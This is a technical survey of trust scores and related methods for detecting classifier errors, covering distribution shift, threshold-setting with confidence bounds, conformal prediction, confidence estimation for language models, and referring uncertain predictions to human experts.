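Trust scores for images usually use distances between a network's features, and an unfamiliar input can have familiar features. Suppose a network keeps only the first coordinate in the example. Class A becomes the points 0 and 1, class B becomes 5 and 6, and an input at (5.5, 100) becomes 5.5. Its trust score for B is 4.5/0.5 = 9, compared with 1.0 in the original coordinates. Absolute distance between features would not detect the input either, because the network has discarded the second coordinate, which was the only sign that the input is unusual.

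Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022), in *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring*, found a similar failure with speech. They trained networks to recognise spoken digits and tested whether a distance-based score could flag other words, such as "left" and "bird". The score flagged these words moderately well with a network that was 85% accurate on digits, but with a network of a different design that was 75% accurate, the scores for words and digits overlapped too much for the score to be useful.

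TRUST-LAPSE multiplies the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class by the input's highest cosine similarity to any stored example. By this definition, the product need not rise steadily as an input becomes less familiar, because the distance rises while the similarity falls. The method still detected unfamiliar inputs better than confidence or a standard Mahalanobis score, as these AUROCs show. They measure how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, not how well it separates errors from correct predictions.

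| Task | Unfamiliar inputs | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | TRUST-LAPSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken digits | Other words | 62.6% | 68.0% | **73.9%** |
| Detecting seizures in brain recordings | Recordings from other hospitals | 35.8% | 63.3% | **77.1%** |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 76.0% | 73.8% | **81.4%** |

The seizure detector was trained on patients aged 20 to 60 at one hospital. An AUROC below 50% means it tended to be more confident on recordings from elsewhere than on recordings like its training data. Absolute distance did much better than confidence on the seizure recordings, but on photographs the standard Mahalanobis score did slightly worse than confidence. Bhaskhar and colleagues mention trust scores as related work but did not test them, so their results do not show how well a ratio of distances would have done.

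### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input. If it correctly classifies 80 of the first 100 scans from a new scanner, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag all 100, while a perfect error detector would flag only the 20 it got wrong.

*TrustLoRA* (2025) makes this distinction when testing another method. It counts both altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong and inputs from new classes as failures, and uses roughly equal numbers of each. The method should accept altered inputs that the classifier gets right.

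The speech experiment shows how much the results depend on which inputs count as familiar. Bhaskhar and colleagues also tested their network on spoken digits from a second collection of recordings, and report that it generalised well to them. When digits from both collections counted as familiar, confidence had an AUROC of 62.1%. When only the first collection counted, its AUROC rose to 81.8%, while that of TRUST-LAPSE fell from 73.9% to 50.6%. Confidence was evidently low on many digits from the second collection. Whether that was a fault or a useful warning depends on whether the network recognised those digits, which the AUROCs do not measure.

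A score that is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs may therefore be no better at detecting errors. Bernhardt and colleagues reached this conclusion for familiar medical images. Jaeger and colleagues compared scoring methods on several sources of failure together, including changes in the data, and found plain confidence best overall.

### Tests of trust scores on shifted data

Jiang and colleagues suggested that trust scores could reveal distribution shift, a change in the inputs that a deployed classifier receives, but did not test this. *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2021) cites the suggestion as a finding, though it also reports its own experiment.

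In one experiment, a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits classified pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which have the same size and format. The clothing had significantly lower trust scores than the digits. Images flagged by a separate outlier detector, which looks for points in unusually sparse regions, had an average trust score of 0.971, compared with 1.319 for the rest. Trust scores gave a warning that confidence did not, because the network was often about 99% confident that a shirt was an eight.

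Geometrically, unfamiliar inputs should have an average score near 1, but ambiguous digits score about the same. In a second experiment, Delaney and colleagues altered misclassified digits to show what would have changed the network's answer. One method often produced blurry, ambiguous images, with an average trust score of 0.977. So a score of 0.97 could come from a blurry digit or from something that is not a digit. They also reported average scores rather than how many pictures of clothing a given threshold would catch.

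Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, tested error detection directly on 59 pairs of training and test sets from different sources, with two network designs for each kind of data. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with errors as the class to find. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. Each cell for the two networks gives the result for the trust score first and confidence second.

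| Data | What changes | Pairs | Standard network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | The collection of digit images | 12 | **0.496** / 0.467 | 0.484 / **0.485** |
| Office-31 | The source of photographs of office objects | 6 | **0.401** / 0.281 | 0.559 / **0.584** |
| CIFAR10-C | Severe image corruption | 19 | 0.494 / **0.505** | **0.568** / 0.550 |
| iWildCam | The location of wildlife cameras | 10 | **0.717** / 0.692 | 0.737 / **0.741** |
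| Amazon reviews | The type of product | 12 | 0.414 / **0.420** | **0.237** / 0.218 |

The trust score and confidence each did better in five of the ten comparisons. The only large gap was on Office-31 with the standard network, where the trust score led by 0.12. Chen and colleagues computed trust scores from the logits, which contain little information that confidence doesn't. Using another feature layer might have given a different result.

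How they set thresholds also affects these numbers. For each score, they chose a threshold that flagged a share of ordinary test predictions equal to the network's error rate on that data, then applied the same threshold to the shifted data. If 40% of the predictions on shifted data are wrong but the threshold flags only 15% of the predictions, the F1 is at most 0.55, even if every flag is correct.

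This probably happened with the digits. The standard network's average confidence differed from its accuracy by about 40 percentage points on the shifted sets. If it was overconfident throughout, it must have misclassified at least 40% of the images on average. Flagging every prediction would then give an F1 of about 0.55 or higher, above the F1 of either score. A threshold chosen on familiar data can therefore miss many errors after a shift, even if the score ranks predictions fairly well.

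Chen and colleagues did much better on most of the data by training new networks to check the original one. The new networks learn from the original labelled examples and the new unlabelled inputs, and the method flags predictions that differ from their majority vote. It then trains the networks to keep disagreeing with the flagged predictions and repeats the process. With the standard network, the method's better version reached an F1 of 0.881 on digits and 0.872 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On Amazon reviews it reached only 0.426, hardly better than confidence. Unlike a trust score, this method needs a batch of new inputs and further training before it can judge any of them.

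Trust scores did less well in Shin and Kim's tests on altered and unusual ImageNet pictures, described in the previous section. They rarely performed as well as confidence, except on DINOv2.

### Monitoring many inputs together

Someone monitoring a deployed classifier can look for a change in the distribution of scores, which is easier to detect than a single unfamiliar input. TRUST-LAPSE uses a statistical test to check whether the latest 25 or 50 scores tend to be higher or lower than a reference set from the training data. For each task, Bhaskhar and colleagues simulated 1,000 streams of 10,000 inputs that switched at random between familiar and unfamiliar data. On brain recordings, the method misjudged fewer than 10% of the inputs in 73% of the streams, and fewer than 20% in 93%. The researchers did not count a delay as an error if the method detected the change within its 50-input window.

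Harikumar and Rana found that such a change can also indicate a loss of accuracy. They tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 on images with added noise or altered brightness, and on images of house numbers. The network's accuracy fell roughly in proportion to how far the distribution of their own score, TRUST, moved from its distribution on the training images. They criticised the trust score of Jiang and colleagues as sensitive to out-of-distribution inputs, but did not include it in the comparison.

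The same kind of monitoring would work with trust scores. They can't separate distant inputs from borderline ones, but that would matter less here, because a rise in either is a reason to investigate. Monitoring only the ratio could still miss some shifts. If inputs that used to lie at (5.5, 0.5) in the earlier example all moved to (7, 0.5), their trust scores would fall only from 6.4 to 5.4, even though the inputs would now lie outside both classes. The denominator would rise from 0.71 to 1.12, so it is worth monitoring too.

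Trust scores can change even when the classifier has not become worse at its task. If a hospital starts to see more patients with early disease, whose scans resemble healthy ones, the average trust score may fall although the classifier reads each kind of scan as well as before. To find out whether the classifier's error rate has risen, the hospital needs a radiologist to label a random sample of recent scans.

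## How can a trust score be combined with confidence and used to refer decisions?

A radiologist cannot tell from a trust score of 3 how likely a diagnosis is to be right, because the score has no fixed range. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018) raised this objection to the method of Jiang and colleagues. Converting scores to percentiles helps only a little, because a prediction at the 90th percentile need not have a 90% chance of being right. If a classifier is 99% accurate, even a prediction at the 10th percentile is probably right.

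The reviewer also objected to the name. Trust usually means a person's attitude towards something they depend on, and the calculation doesn't involve a person. The reviewer still advised against the word after reading the reply from Jiang and colleagues. The criticism is fair because the score measures only how well stored examples support a prediction. The missing scale is a practical problem that can be solved with labelled examples that neither the classifier nor the trust score has used.

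### Setting a threshold on held-out data

The simplest way to turn a trust score into a probability is to group held-out predictions by score and find the fraction in each group that are correct. Suppose 200 of a hospital's held-out scans have scores between 1.5 and 2, and the classifier labels 184 of them correctly. A new prediction with a score in that range then has roughly a 92% chance of being correct.

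If the hospital has a probability that the classifier is wrong about a scan, it can weigh the expected cost of an error against the cost of a referral. Suppose an error costs 100 units, a radiologist's time costs 5, and the radiologist misreads 2% of referred scans. A referral then costs 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7 units on average, so it is worthwhile when the classifier's chance of error is above 7%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes a similar trade-off and adds a limit on how many cases reviewers can handle.

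A user who only wants to keep the error rate below some limit can set a threshold on the score and doesn't need probabilities. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses such a threshold for identifying molecules, and the approach works with any score.

Suppose the hospital fixes a threshold of 2 before it looks at the labels. Of the held-out predictions, 59 reach the threshold, and all 59 are right. If the true error rate among such predictions is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^{59}$. Setting this to 5% gives

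$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/59} \approx 0.0495$$

If the error rate were above 5%, an error-free result like this would occur less than 5% of the time. So the hospital has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 5% on the error rate.

This is the smallest sample that can give such a bound. With one error the hospital would need 93 accepted predictions, and with two errors 124. Even if the true error rate is only 1%, there is a 45% chance of at least one error among 59 predictions, so labeling more than 59 is wise.

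The calculation fails if the hospital tries several thresholds on the same scans and keeps the best one, because that threshold may have done well by chance. To allow for testing ten thresholds, the hospital could require a 99.5% bound for each, which takes 104 accepted predictions without an error. Or it could choose a threshold on one set of scans and test it on another. The paper on financial documents requires this kind of split and forbids loosening the threshold after seeing the test errors. If no threshold meets the limits, the system should not process documents on its own.

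The held-out scans must also come from the same source as future ones, because a bound computed on last year's scans may not hold for a new scanner.

When a classifier accepts only a few predictions, its error rate on them remains uncertain even if all of them are correct. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a classifier for defects in industrial surfaces that accepts a prediction only if its confidence is at least 90%. On 270 test images, it accepted 33, all correctly, and sent the other 237 to a person. The formula above gives an upper bound of 8.7% on the error rate among accepted images. But the classifier made only two errors on all 270 images, so accepting every prediction would have given a bound of about 2.3%.

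Both errors had a confidence below 60%, so a threshold of 60% would have caught both while referring only 14 images. The threshold would need to be tested on new images, because it was chosen by looking at these.

### Conformal prediction and an older version of the ratio

Conformal prediction gives distances a scale in another way. It returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. To build the set, it needs a nonconformity measure, a number that is high when an input and a candidate label look out of place among the labelled examples. One common choice is

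$$A(x,y) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest example labelled } y}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest example with another label}}$$

Conformal prediction computes this ratio for every possible label. For the predicted label, the ratio is one over the trust score, apart from the density filter. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019) cites a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues for the ratio, so it is at least 13 years older than the trust score. Jiang and colleagues added the filter, the theorems about the Bayes-optimal classifier and the idea of using the ratio to check another classifier.

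Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, use it to tell two species of iris apart by sepal length. They have 24 labelled flowers and a new one whose sepal length is 6.8. The nearest *versicolor* is at 6.7 and the nearest *setosa* at 5.5. The nonconformity of "versicolor" is therefore 0.1/1.3 = 0.077, which corresponds to a trust score of 13.

For each label, the method adds the new flower to the data with that label and computes the nonconformity of all 25 flowers. The label's p-value is the share of these flowers whose nonconformity is at least as high as the new flower's. The p-value is 8/25 (0.32) for "versicolor" and 2/25 (0.08) for "setosa". The set contains every label whose p-value is above the chosen error rate. At an error rate of 10% it contains only "versicolor", but at 5% it contains both labels.

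So even a trust score of 13 does not rule out the other species at the 5% level. With 25 flowers, the lowest possible p-value is 4%, and one unusual *versicolor*, with a sepal as short as those of several *setosa* flowers, raises the p-value for "setosa" to 8%.

The guarantee requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The guarantee then holds for any distance measure, whereas Theorem 4 requires a margin between the classes. A poor distance measure makes the sets larger but no less reliable.

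A hospital could accept a prediction when its set contains one label and refer it otherwise. The guarantee covers all the sets together, so the error rate among accepted predictions can be higher. Suppose a two-class method with a 5% error rate produces 1,000 sets, of which 950 contain the true label. If 500 sets contain both labels, they must include the true one, so all 50 errors are among the other 500, and the error rate among accepted predictions could be 10%. A hospital that wants to limit that rate still needs a test like the one with 59 predictions.

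### Prediction sets that use confidence and trust scores together

Averages can hide failures on difficult inputs too. Kaur and colleagues give the example of a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of patients. Sets that contain the right diagnosis only for those patients meet a 90% target but are useless for the other 10%.

They found that standard sets tend to miss the true label when the classifier is confident but wrong, especially if it ranks the true class low. The true class's rank is unknown for a new image, so they used the trust score in its place.

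Their main method scores each candidate label by adding the probabilities of the classes ranked above it. If the probabilities are 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the four labels score 0, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95. The prediction set includes every label that scores at or below a threshold, so a threshold of 0.7 gives the first two labels and a threshold of 0.9 gives the first three. Standard conformal prediction uses one threshold for all images, set so that about 90% of the true labels in a separate calibration set score at or below it.

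Kaur and colleagues let the threshold vary with confidence and the trust score. They fitted a 21-term polynomial of degree five in these two numbers to estimate the 90th percentile of the true label's score. The fit penalises a threshold that is too low nine times as heavily as one too high by the same amount. If confident predictions with low trust scores often miss the true label, the threshold for them rises and their prediction sets grow.

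The tests used ImageNet, Places365 and a "long-tail" version of each, in which some classes have as few as five training images. The trust scores came from the penultimate layer, without the density filter. To evaluate the sets, Kaur and colleagues divided the images into ten bands by confidence and each band into four groups by trust score. The coverage gap is the average difference across groups, in percentage points, between the 90% target and the share of sets that contain the true label. They also computed the gap with groups based on the true class's rank instead of the trust score. Each cell below gives the standard method first and the adjusted one second.

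| Dataset | Gap by confidence and trust score | Gap by confidence and true rank | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.4 / **4.4** | 33.1 / **23.7** | **4.3** / 22.4 |
| ImageNet, long-tail | 4.5 / **2.2** | 19.9 / **17.1** | **50.4** / 58.6 |
| Places365 | 5.8 / **4.4** | 25.6 / **22.1** | **14.2** / 16.0 |
| Places365, long-tail | 5.6 / **1.7** | 13.2 / **11.8** | 43.5 / **37.1** |

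The first gap should shrink because the method adjusts for the same two numbers that define the groups. The second gap is a better test because the method never uses a test image's true rank. The second gap also shrank on all four datasets but remained large.

On ImageNet, the improvement made the sets five times as large. Much of this growth came from how labels were scored. With a score that penalises long lists, the sets grew only from 3.0 to 5.8 labels, and the gaps improved by about as much. A simpler method, which sets a separate threshold for each of the 40 groups, achieved nearly the same result as the polynomial, reducing the ImageNet gap by true rank to 23.8 with sets of 7.2 labels.

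Kaur and colleagues also ran tests on photographs of 114 skin conditions, where the training data contain fewer images of dark skin. The average gap across skin types fell from 1.88 to 1.73 points, and coverage of the worst-served group rose from 86% to 87%. The drop in the average gap is about the size of its standard error, so it is weak evidence of fairer results. None of the comparisons adjusts for confidence alone, so it is unclear how much the trust score contributed.

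A set of 22 labels is a good reason to refer an image to a person, while a set of two or three might help the person classify it. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) combined prediction sets with referral by passing some images to people without a set and giving them smaller sets for the rest. Participants classified images more accurately than with ordinary sets and reported more trust in the model, which is trust in the NeurIPS reviewer's sense.

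### Learning how much weight to give the neighbours

Another approach is to learn a single score from both the neighbours and the classifier's output. RED improved on confidence by learning a correction to it, but in *ShiftGuard*, adding distance to a regression made the ranking worse.

NeighborAgg, the method of Xiong and colleagues, uses more information than a trust score. It finds the nearest $K$ training examples in each class and converts each distance $r$ into a similarity $e^{-r}$. A small neural network takes these similarities and the classifier's probabilities for all the classes, and learns from labelled validation data to estimate the probability of each class. NeighborAgg's score is the network's estimate for the class that the classifier predicted.

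The network can learn, for example, that neighbours are informative for some classes and misleading for others, whereas a trust score gives the same weight to distances in every class. On the Landsat satellite data, the network tended to give the classifier's output more weight for classes where it gave neighbours less, with a correlation of −0.90 between the two weights.

NeighborAgg had a higher AUROC than both the trust score and confidence in all nine tabular comparisons described earlier. Its lead over the trust score ranged from about 2 to 10 points. The table gives AUPR-Error for neural networks on the same tabular datasets and on images.

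| Dataset | Trust score | Confidence | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 32.3% | 39.6% | **65.8%** |
| Landsat | 41.9% | 40.3% | **57.8%** |
| Credit-card default | 26.6% | 34.2% | **35.6%** |
| MNIST | 78.5% | 46.7% | **81.0%** |
| Fashion-MNIST | 47.3% | 44.2% | **48.8%** |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 54.4% | **65.3%** |

NeighborAgg's gain on tabular data comes partly from learning and partly from combining two sources. A version that used only the neighbours generally did better than the trust score, and the full version did better still. On images, NeighborAgg barely improved on the trust score, and the difference on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between runs.

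The trust score also beat confidence on CIFAR-10 in this study, with an AUROC of 87.0% against 83.7%, whereas Corbière and colleagues found the opposite. The classifiers in this study were probably less accurate than Corbière's network. Confidence had a lower AUROC but a higher AUPR-Error than it did with that network, and a higher error rate tends to produce this combination. The result fits the pattern that trust scores help most with weaker classifiers, but it is an exception to their poor record on photographs.

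NeighborAgg needs labelled validation data and has many weights to learn when there are many classes. With ten neighbours per class, the part that handles similarities has 1,000 weights for CIFAR-10's ten classes and ten million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A trust score has no weights to learn, so it may be the better choice when few labels are available.

### Language models

A language model can answer a question in countless ways, so there is no fixed list of classes and no nearest other class. Past questions can still help if someone has recorded whether the model answered them correctly.

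*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, August 2026) describes such a method. It turns each question into a list of numbers and finds the 20 most similar questions in a reference set. A logistic regression or random forest then estimates the chance that the new answer is right, using the similarity of those questions, whether the model answered each one correctly, and existing uncertainty scores. If the model answered only 6 of the 20 correctly, for example, its new answer is doubtful even if it sounds certain.

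One of the existing scores is stated confidence, the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Others measure how much the answers differ in meaning when the model is asked the question 20 more times. The table gives AUROC for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on four sets of questions.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Stated confidence and neighbours | Best score from repeated answers | All combined |
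|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 74.3% | 74.7% | 64.5% | **77.0%** |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 71.5% | 73.5% | 70.9% | **77.4%** |
| SciQ (science exams) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 65.3% | **91.1%** |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 63.2% | 66.7% | 76.9% | **78.2%** |

The third column shows an ablation that leaves out the repeated answers. Adding neighbours to stated confidence alone raised AUROC in 11 of 12 tests on GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions. The average gain was about 1.5 points and was nearly the same for all three model sizes. The gains in the last column are larger, but they also depend on the repeated answers, which require many more calls to the model.

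Labelled questions helped calibration more. On Natural Questions, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.32. The method with neighbours reduced it to 0.025, but temperature scaling alone reduced it to 0.016. Correcting the model's general overconfidence was easier than finding out which answers were wrong.

Like a trust score, this method needs stored examples and a good measure of similarity, but not access to the model's internals. A trust score uses the true classes of nearby inputs, so it can indicate that another class fits better, whereas Mbacke and colleagues record whether the model was right on nearby questions. Their approach is closer to the score of Heng and Soh. Two contradictory answers to the same question get the same neighbour information, so only the other scores can distinguish between them.

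The theorems about trust scores do not apply here, because they concern distances between classes. Maintenance also takes more work, because someone must collect and grade a language model's new answers to the reference questions each time the vendor updates the model. The true classes stored for a trust score do not change.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) gives an example of scores that are well calibrated but of little use for referral. A small language model rated its own answers, about 81% of which were right. The ratings had a calibration error of 0.07, but they took only 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers and were little better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A detector trained on the model's hidden states (its internal activations) had a worse calibration error, 0.22, but an AUROC of 88%. At a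 threshold of 0.5, it accepted 76% of the right answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were right.

Alves and Vermeersch set thresholds on validation data to reach a target accuracy, as a user of trust scores would. They note that these thresholds give no guarantee for future answers. The bound from the 59 predictions could provide one if the user computed it on new answers from the same source.

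A user of a closed model cannot read its hidden states. In the same study, detectors that used only the text of questions and answers reached an AUROC of 80%. Lacking hidden states may lower AUROC less when several outside signals are available. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the text with token probabilities and repeated answers, for questions about cybersecurity. Adding hidden states to these signals raised AUROC by about 0.4 points on open-ended questions and 4 points on multiple-choice ones. The loss would be larger for users of services that don't return token probabilities.

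### When a person takes over

At least one experiment has used trust scores together with confidence to choose which predictions to refer to a person. Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models*, tested this on pictures of digits and clothing with added noise or altered contrast. Their system flagged predictions with a confidence between 65% and 95% but a trust score below 1, calculated from distances between an autoencoder's codes for the images. In each of 20 rounds, a person labelled 15 of the flagged images, and the classifier then trained on them.

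Accuracy rose more than when the person labelled 15 random images per round. But the system also trained on slanted copies of the flagged images and not of the random ones, so the copies may explain part of the gain. A comparison with images chosen by low confidence would also have been useful. The rule treated every prediction with a confidence above 95% as safe, so it could not catch any errors among those predictions. The experiment mainly measured the accuracy of the retrained classifier, so it is better evidence for choosing training images than for referring decisions.

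Even a perfect error detector can refer the wrong cases, because the human expert may also get them wrong. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) notes that a threshold on the classifier's confidence ignores the expert's ability, and the same is true of a threshold on a trust score. Suppose a classifier has a 70% chance of being right about a blurry scan and a radiologist has a 60% chance. Referring the scan makes an error more likely, even though the classifier's prediction is doubtful. One remedy is to train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and to refer a case only if the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier.

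How a system presents a referral also matters. In an experiment in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people did significantly better when they learned that the system had deferred to them but did not see its prediction. A hospital might therefore tell the radiologist that a scan needs a closer look, but withhold the classifier's label until the radiologist has made a diagnosis. It is probably best to withhold the nearest other class, which Alibi provides, because it could influence the radiologist in the same way.

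The hospital can check whether referral works by comparing the radiologist's diagnoses with the true ones on a sample of referred scans. The paper on financial documents recommends counting the machine errors that reviewers accept and the correct outputs they change. If reviewers often make either mistake, moving the trust-score threshold will not solve the problem.
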